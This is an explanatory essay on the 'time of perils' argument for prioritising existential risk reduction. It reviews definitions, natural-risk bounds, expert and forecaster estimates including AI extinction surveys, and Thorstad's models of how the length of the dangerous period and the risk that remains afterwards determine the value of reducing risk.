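# If humanity survives the next fifty years, is it safe? The argument for putting risk reduction before faster technology

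## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Proponents of the time of perils argument hold that technology has recently given humanity the means to destroy itself, that this danger will last for a limited time, and that humanity can expect a very long future at low risk if it survives. Many of them conclude that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should first help humanity through the dangerous period, and only then try to make good things arrive sooner, even a cure for ageing. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Moral philosophers, including Derek Parfit, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, have since done much of the work on the argument.

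The argument concerns existential catastrophe. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Parfit's comparison of two wars illustrates what counts. If a war killed 99 per cent of eight billion people, 80 million would survive, and if their descendants rebuilt over the following centuries, the war would not have been an existential catastrophe. A war that killed everyone would be one, and Parfit thought it many times worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. The period matters because a risk of one in a hundred per year gives humanity a 37 per cent chance of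 lasting a century, while a risk of one in a hundred per century gives it a 99 per cent chance.

### The premises

The reasoning has five steps.

1. Existential risk is unusually high now, compared with the past and with the far future.
2. The extra risk comes from new technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence.
3. The high risk is temporary. If humanity survives a bounded period (the window), the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.
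4. Deliberate effort during the window can reduce the risk.
5. Therefore effort spent on survival now is worth more than the same effort spent on bringing a benefit forward.

The time of perils hypothesis is the prediction that the risk is high now and will fall to a very low level after the window. It includes no advice about what to do. The claim that the future is safe depends mainly on the danger being temporary, since a high risk from technology could also last forever. The word "unusually" also matters because, as MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, if risk is high today but will be higher later, the later period might be the more important one.

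Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that humanity's power grew through farming, science and industry until the first atomic bomb put self-destruction within reach, while the wisdom to handle that power grew slowly if at all. He finds hope in the same history because people cause the greatest risks and so can reduce them. A human cause does show that nature has not fixed the size of the risk, but it does not follow that any particular government can reduce it. In Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against the explicit orders of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The same account also gives some reason for hope, since Khrushchev ended the crisis the next morning, partly because he knew he could not restrain the forces in Cuba.

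Even if effort can reduce the risk, the conclusion about priorities depends on the judgement that what lies beyond the window is worth far more than getting some improvement a few years or decades early. The five steps leave this judgement unstated. Anissimov makes it explicitly in *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, where he ranks preventing existential disaster above research on longer life.

So a person can believe that the danger will pass and still reject putting risk reduction first. They might think that nobody can affect the outcome, in which case, MacAskill remarks, the time of perils would be of historical interest but would have no bearing on what anyone ought to do. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives another reason. It accepts for the sake of argument that effects on the long-term future matter most, but denies that preventing existential catastrophe always comes first. It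 argues that many other projects rival prevention in expected value (value weighted by probability), and its argument depends on questions such as how good the best possible futures would be and whether people's moral views will converge over time.

MacAskill raises the further possibility of doing neither yet. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the far future has some reason to save and let later, better-informed people spend. The reply is that today's opportunities may be unusually good and unavailable later. The strength of that reply depends partly on how long the dangerous period lasts. In fifty years the same investment grows about elevenfold, and if the danger ends then, money held any longer will come too late to reduce it. Someone who expects the danger to last several centuries can wait much longer.

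Conversely, someone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe within a few decades has reason to prevent it for the sake of people alive today, whether or not the following ten thousand years are safe.

### The concepts, with a number for each

Period risk is the risk within one stretch of time, and cumulative risk is the total risk over many stretches. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports an example from Ord. Humanity has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 540 million. The natural risk must therefore be much smaller, and Ord puts it at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 82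 per cent, which is consistent with humanity's survival so far.

Running the same calculation forwards shows how low the risk must be for humanity to count as safe. Ord notes that a typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 per century, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting another million years. A risk that would seem negligible within one lifetime is therefore still too high for the futures these authors have in mind, which run to hundreds of millions of years. The post-window risk, meaning the risk per century that remains after the window has closed, must be minute or keep falling.

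State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, if two hostile powers kept missiles ready to launch, and the chance of a war that permanently ended civilisation were 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the cumulative risk would be about 5 per cent after fifty years and nearly 10 per cent after a hundred. Transition risk arises once, in passing from one condition to another. If building the first machine more capable than any human carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk would be 5 per cent whether the transition took ten years or fifty.

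The distinction affects what speed can achieve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that faster technological development shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology, which helps only where risk builds up over time. The distinction also affects what it would mean to be safe after fifty years. A transition might be over by then, but a state risk lasts until somebody ends the condition that produces it, for instance by dismantling the missiles.

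The remaining two concepts concern whose welfare counts. On the impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. On the person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count, which here means people already alive. Ord dedicates his book in part to the seven billion people now living and the trillions to come. If we assume seven billion living people and only one trillion future people, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of seven million living people. The impersonal view adds a billion future lives, more than a hundred times as many. Most of the argument's unstated judgement about value comes from counting these future lives. Without them, the choice between improving humanity's chance of survival and curing ageing sooner is much closer.

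### How long each author expects the danger to last

In the passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that later writers quote, Sagan imagined a pattern repeated on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, science follows, and the new species soon has the power to alter its world. Some civilisations survive because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done", while others perish. Sagan did not suggest that the danger passes by itself, and the passage gives no number of years or other basis for estimating when it might end on Earth.

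Parfit thought the dangerous period could last a few centuries, and MacAskill collects three of his statements about it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought no other period would be as dangerous or decide as much, but that humanity would survive it by acting wisely over the next few centuries, and later generations could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk at Oxford in 2015, he went further and said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe.

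MacAskill observes that Parfit's books assert all this without arguing for it. The talk's one argument is that many things could end human history, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and that people can guard against a good number of them by settling other planets. After that, the period will be less critical. Asteroids cannot explain why the danger should be greatest now, because they were about as likely to strike a thousand years ago. The argument does give a reason for the danger to end, but the date is as uncertain as when a settlement will first be able to survive without Earth.

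MacAskill concludes that the hinge of history claim, that a unit of resources spent directly today does more expected good than at any other time, is quite unlikely to be true. But whether the claim is true depends on what people know as well as on how much danger they face. In his terms, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but was in no position to know it, would have lived at a pivotal time and still had little influence. His conclusion therefore leaves open whether existential risk is high now and will later fall.

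Thorstad counts Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, among those who think humanity is living through a uniquely perilous period, and reports that in 2003 Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapse by 2100. An announcement for a talk by James Martin on his book *The Meaning of the 21st Century* gives Rees's estimate as a 50-50 chance that humanity survives the century. That is much grimmer, because people can survive a collapse and rebuild. Both versions stop at 2100, so neither implies that the risk drops afterwards. An essay in Times Higher Education comes closer to claiming a permanent effect, saying that human choices in this century could ensure the perpetual future of life, on Earth and perhaps far beyond, or foreclose that future.

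Other writers use the same time horizon. Common Dreams (2021) contrasts Parfit's horizon of a few centuries with the view of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy, who sees a good chance that humanity will begin to populate the galaxy this century. Quartz's *The human race could live forever*, a popular version of the argument, describes the next hundred years as the period humanity has to survive.

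The period Ord calls the Precipice began with the first atomic test and will likely end within a few centuries. He estimates the existential risk this century at one in six, and expects it to rise in later centuries if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. Even if the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten. Ord infers that the period cannot last long, because humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself.

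The arithmetic implies that humanity cannot survive high risk for long, but it does not establish which of the two endings is more likely. Ord thinks humanity will probably come through, but his reason is separate from the arithmetic and amounts to confidence that people will rise to the challenge. The researcher Carl Shulman gives more specific reasons, all technological, in a comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*. He too expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and Thorstad's definition of the hypothesis includes the phrase "several centuries".

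Fifty years is shorter than any of these periods. In 2004, Anissimov ranked the main existential risks over the following thirty years, but he did not say when humanity would be past them. Two statements do give a period of about fifty years, and both start from population.

In his 2006 book, Martin, a technology consultant, compares the twenty-first century to a river canyon that is narrowest in the middle. He expected world population to peak at about 8.9 billion around mid-century, when food, water and soil would be under their greatest strain, while terrible weapons kept getting cheaper. He hoped for calmer times after that. His account differs from the time of perils hypothesis in two ways. First, although he says that this could be humanity's last century, the failure he describes most directly is a disruption that sets humanity back by centuries, from which it could recover. Second,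 he expects new upheaval afterwards rather than safety, as people gain the power to redesign human beings and machine intelligence rapidly surpasses their own.

UIA's *Recognizing challenges*, an unsigned entry in the online encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations, opens with "The next fifty years are a special time." Its reasons are environmental: it expects human population to peak or nearly peak by 2050, and says that with luck and effort, carbon dioxide and toxic chemical output, species loss and soil erosion will never again be so great. It argues that the health of the planet for centuries to come is at stake, but its argument doesn't involve human extinction. The entry's fifty years end in 2050, which dates the text to about 2000, so roughly half of that period has already passed.

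Martin and the UIA entry can give a date because they write about quantities that peak. Demographers can estimate when a population will stop growing, and some of the pressure on land and water should ease after that. Demography gives no end date for the dangers that concern Ord and Parfit, because once people know how to make a nuclear weapon or a pathogen, they tend to keep that knowledge.

Forecasts about artificial intelligence can also lead to a figure near fifty years. MacAskill quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and says that a far greater intelligence might follow fairly soon. Bostrom called the challenge this poses probably the last that humanity will ever face. On this view the danger is a transition, which would end, well or badly, once some agent had the power to settle the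 course of the future. But Bostrom also allowed a real chance that the machines would come considerably sooner or much later. Mid-century is one plausible date for the transition to begin, and he did not claim that humanity would be safe by then.

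## How dangerous are the next fifty years thought to be?

The time of perils hypothesis involves comparing present risk with past risk. Past risk is easier to estimate, because humanity would probably not have survived so long if the natural risk had been high.

### Natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humanity has survived to rule out high rates of natural extinction. Adding up the known hazards would leave out any that nobody has discovered. If the chance of extinction in a year is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as almost impossible. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would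 be one in ten, which is a weaker reason to reject the rate. If we count the 2 million years of the whole genus *Homo*, the weaker bound falls to one in 870,000 a year.

Per century, those three bounds are about one in 140, one in 870 and one in 8,700. Ord's figure of one in 10,000 is close to the last of them, so it depends on the longer record. The survival of *Homo sapiens* alone is compatible with a natural risk roughly ten times higher than Ord's figure. Other evidence favours his lower figure. The median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, and asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every 6 million years.

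Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own record, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates had been very high, most of the few lineages to reach science would have done so quickly, and would now see a short record. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship never doubles the bounds. The correction is large only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

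The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, so it puts almost no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, if the risk of extinction were 2.8 per cent a year, humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of lasting from 1945 until now, and would have a 76 per cent chance of extinction over the next fifty years. Nobody proposes a figure so high for nuclear weapons, but survival since 1945 is weak evidence against it. The record for engineered pathogens and machines more capable than people is even shorter or does not exist.

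Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also show how easily a human-caused risk could exceed the natural one. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If such a war had a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The comparison depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption.

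### Estimates of the total risk

Researchers have no record to work from, so they have mostly asked people what they think, and the figures people usually repeat are opinions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, by Beard, Rowe and Fox, reviews other techniques, including toy models and fault trees (diagrams of the separate failures that must combine to produce a disaster).

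Ord's one in six is one author's judgement, and it covers existential catastrophe of every kind, not only extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports older estimates from an informal questionnaire at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008. Participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. They put the chance of extinction from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) at 5 per cent, the same as for superintelligent AI, compared with 2 per cent for engineered pandemics and 1 per cent for nuclear war. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about disasters, and the analysis left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. The survey is now mainly useful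 as a record of what a small group feared before modern AI existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt between June and October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, gave their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For catastrophe, which includes disasters that most people would survive, the median was 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters.

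Months of argument did little to close the gap, which was widest on AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, although these dangers have little in common technically. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general, and participants seem to have formed their views on that before they arrived.

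Even the superforecasters' 1 per cent, the lower of the two groups' estimates, supports the premise that risk is unusually high now compared with the past. Ord's natural rate would give less than 0.01 per cent over the same 78 years, so the superforecasters' estimate is more than a hundred times the natural level.

### The newest estimates

Most surveys since then have covered only AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is higher because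 a minority gave very large figures. The question set no time limit. The organisers assigned different wordings at random, including one limited to a hundred years, and the median for each was 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

Such results change as people repeat them. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (November 2026) quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, as saying that the median view in AI Impacts' surveys was something like a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". But the 2023 survey question also covered outcomes in which people stay alive but permanently lose control of their future.

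Some AI insiders now give much higher figures for much shorter periods. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), in the L.A. Times, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the AI company Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. That is at least as high as Ord's estimate for AI over a whole century. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01 per cent.

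Two small polls from the autumn of 2026 found similar disagreement. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, and that nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 per cent, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a figure.

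The most useful new forecasts are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because it gives separate figures for separate dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel for it in May and June 2026. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert expects a 1 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent. In the faster scenario, the median expert expects a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100.

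### From a century to fifty years

A risk estimate for a century can be converted to fifty years by assuming that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving a century is then the square of the chance of surviving fifty years. Ord's one in six risk leaves a five in six chance of surviving the century, whose square root is 0.913, so the risk over fifty years is about 8.7 per cent. A risk of 20 per cent per century becomes about 10.6 per cent, and 1 per cent becomes about 0.5 per cent.

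Forecasts "by 2100" cover less than a century, so a larger share of the risk they estimate falls within the next fifty years than in a forecast covering a full century. The table uses each forecast's actual period.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Stated risk | Fifty years at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 8.7% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | Extinction | 2008–2100 | 19% | 10.8% |
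| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Catastrophe | 2022–2100 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Extinction | 2022–2100 | 6% | 3.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Extinction | 2022–2100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die | 2026–2100 | 15% | 10.4% |

The last column assumes constant risk, which anyone who believes in a limited window of danger must reject. If all of Ord's one-in-six risk fell within the next fifty years, the fifty-year risk would be 16.7 per cent, nearly twice the figure in the table. If the most dangerous technologies were still sixty years away, the fifty-year risk could be close to zero.

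The error can be larger when the estimate covers a short period. Suppose Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 per cent for ten years. If that risk recurred every decade, the chance of extinction over fifty years would be 41 per cent. But if the danger lies in a single transition to superhuman AI that ends within the first decade, the fifty-year figure stays at 10 per cent.

In the rapid case, the 2026 panel's medians imply a risk of mass death from AI of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 per cent a year from then until 2100. The median expert seems to expect the danger to fall by about half, which gives some support to the idea of a peak but is far short of a drop to almost nothing. The calculation is approximate because the median for each date may belong to a different person, and it does not cover extinction specifically.

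### What the numbers are worth

Nobody can check an estimated probability of human extinction the way weather forecasters check theirs, by seeing whether it rains on 10 per cent of the days to which they gave a 10 per cent chance. Extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, objecting that a scientific claim must be one that somebody could prove or disprove.

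Researchers can at least check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three tests of language models, experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent, and superforecasters only 7 to 20 per cent. This is a weak reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk, because the participants who feared AI most and least had largely agreed about near-term developments. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, which these test results can't settle.

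Estimates also depend on who answers. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that people willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange conclusions. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI researchers' question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to self-selection, but also to the changed wording and two years of progress in AI.

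The form of the question can matter even more than the choice of respondents. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to state extinction risks as odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1 per cent on one form and one in a million on another. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, since most experts already had views and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. That is plausible, but no one who replied in the discussion cited a test of it. An effect a thousandth as strong would still turn 1 per cent into 0.001 per cent.

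Another difficulty is that people use "catastrophe" for very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. This sounds far worse than any figure in the table because the threshold for catastrophe was only around a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and Covid-19 passed both. Extinction is much harder to bring about. As *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. A high probability of catastrophe in the study's sense is therefore poor evidence for a high probability of extinction, and the argument for putting survival first depends on the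 probability of extinction or permanent collapse.

Asking language models instead of people does not avoid these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the question that AI researchers were asked. The models learn from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their agreement with people adds little evidence.

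Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, accepts much of this criticism but gives a number anyway. In September 2026 he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it," but called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The defence of giving a number is that decisions need some estimate. A government that leaves extinction out of its plans because nobody can measure the risk is spending as if the risk were zero, and that guess has less support than most of the estimates above.

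This defence works well for deciding whether to act at all. Even if the superforecasters are right and the risk over fifty years is 0.6 per cent, the expected loss is about 50 million of the people now alive. The defence works less well for deciding what to do first. Ord thinks engineered pathogens are about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Part of that difference may come from the two definitions, but a donor choosing between pandemic defences and arms control would still get opposite answers from Ord and the superforecasters.

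## How much does it matter whether the danger ends?

How much good a donor would do by reducing present risk depends both on the size of that risk and on how long humanity can expect to last afterwards, and therefore on how dangerous later centuries will be. People often assume that the higher a risk is, the more it matters to reduce it, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a model devised by Ord to argue that a high risk can instead make reducing it matter less.

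### If the danger never ends

Ord's Simple Model makes three assumptions. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. The existential risk in each century is the same, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected value of the future is:

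v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, which is close to Ord's one in six, the whole human future is worth four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. A 10 per cent cut would bring a risk of 20 per cent down to 18 per cent. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, which here is two percentage points. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and the future that follows, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

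The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A 10 per cent cut removes more risk when the risk is high, but the survivors then face the same high risk in the next century, so their future has less expected value. These two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

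Gaining one more century would still be very valuable, but most projects would achieve far less. Thorstad imagines one that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so the project is worth about ten months of one person's life. Lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

Thorstad then changes the assumptions to see whether reducing risk can be shown to be more valuable. Halving a high risk may be harder than halving a low one, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. But this weakens the case for reducing risk if the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only six months if the risk is 20 per cent.

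Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. If the second century is worth twice as much as the present one, the third three times as much, and so on, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half of a present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 present centuries, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5. Growth makes a far bigger difference when the risk is low. If the risk is 0.2 per cent per century and value grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut is worth 49,950 present centuries.

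Today's work might also make later centuries safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut in the risk of every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of a century. A 90 per cent cut in every century is worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of anything people could do now that would still be lowering the risk a million years later.

### If the danger does end

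The remaining change is to let the danger end. Suppose the window lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then falls to a lower level and stays there. Let S be the value of the safe future after the window. The Simple Model gives S if we replace r with the post-window risk. If that risk is 0.1 per cent per century, S is 999 centuries.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

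fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × S

The first part is the gain within the window, which can never exceed fv. The total depends almost entirely on the second part, which is the product of three terms. These are r × f, the chance that the cut prevents extinction this century; (1 − r)^(N−1), the chance that humanity then survives the rest of the window; and S, the value of getting through it. With a risk of 20 per cent, a cut of 10 per cent, a window of two centuries and a post-window risk of 0.1 per cent, the second part is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries.

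Thorstad's table gives the value of the same cut, in centuries, for other windows and other post-window risks.

| Post-window risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 centuries for a two-century window and a risk of 0.1 per cent, but its formula and table give 16.)

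The argument for putting survival first therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the period lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of getting through it, so the safe future adds almost no expected value, however good it is. If the period is short but the risk then falls only to 1 per cent per century, a twentieth of what it was, humanity can still expect only about 99 more centuries.

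Thorstad uses one person's life to illustrate why the length of the dangerous period matters. Suppose you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if you reach Monday. You have a 64 per cent chance of getting there, and it makes sense to spend heavily on improving it. If the same daily risk lasts a whole year, your chance of surviving is less than one in a billion billion billion. No precaution you take today will raise it much, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

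The formula also implies that Thorstad's claim that a higher risk weakens the case for reducing it holds only when r is above 1/N. As r rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks, and their product is largest when r equals 1/N. If the window lasts twenty centuries, a 10 per cent cut is worth more at a risk of 5 per cent per century than at 20 per cent. But if it lasts two centuries, a higher risk makes the cut more valuable until the risk reaches 50 per cent. Someone who expects the danger to end soon is therefore right to make the common assumption that Thorstad attacks, that a higher risk strengthens the case for reducing it.

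### A window of fifty years

The same reasoning applies to a window of fifty years, over which a constant risk of 20 per cent per century comes to 10.6 per cent. Cutting that risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 1.06 percentage points. If the risk after the window is 0.1 per cent per century, the cut is worth about 10.5 centuries. If the danger never ends, the same cut is worth five years.

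A 10 per cent cut in risk is worth 10.5 centuries with a fifty-year window and 16 with a two-century window, because there is less risk to cut in fifty years. Each percentage point removed is worth more in the shorter window, about ten centuries compared with eight. If the whole 20 per cent risk fell within the next fifty years, the same 10 per cent cut would be worth about 20 centuries.

The risk after the fifty years matters just as much here. If it is 1 per cent per century, the cut in the fifty-year risk is worth about one century. If it is 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth 106 centuries.

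In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that Earth would have a population of ten billion for the next million years. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2 per cent per century, the programme would cost 12.5 cents for each year of life saved.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that other dangers could end this long future even if the biological one did not. If the total risk is 20 per cent in every century, the cost of saving a year of life rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

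That correction depends on the danger being permanent. If this century were the last dangerous one and the risk then fell to 0.1 per cent per century, the same programme would save a year of life for about $1.25, even if it had no effect on later centuries. With no later risk, the cost would return to 12.5 cents. The programme could therefore be 80 times as cost-effective as ordinary health charity, or less cost-effective, depending on how much risk remains after this century.

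Even when risk is low, the value of the future depends on how many people will live in it. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 or 30 billion people have yet to be born. At ten billion lives per century, that is equivalent to two or three centuries, and the cut in the fifty-year risk would be worth about three years. The projection assumes that birth rates stay below replacement for many centuries, which nobody can predict with confidence.

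Settling other planets could make the future much larger, but even then the extinction risk would have to be fairly low to justify putting survival first. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on helping humanity survive the next thousand years. He assumes that people will then spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. On these assumptions, spending on survival does more good if the extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad thinks each colony would need about a thousand years to fill up before anyone wanted to leave. With that delay, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent per century.

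### Must the risk fall so far?

One reply to Thorstad is that a constant risk is unrealistic, because a larger and more widely spread population is harder to destroy. If humanity had five settlements that could each survive alone, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be one in 100,000. The weak point in this reply is the assumption of independence, because a pathogen or a hostile machine, unlike an asteroid, might travel between planets. A larger population also contains more people who could build a weapon.

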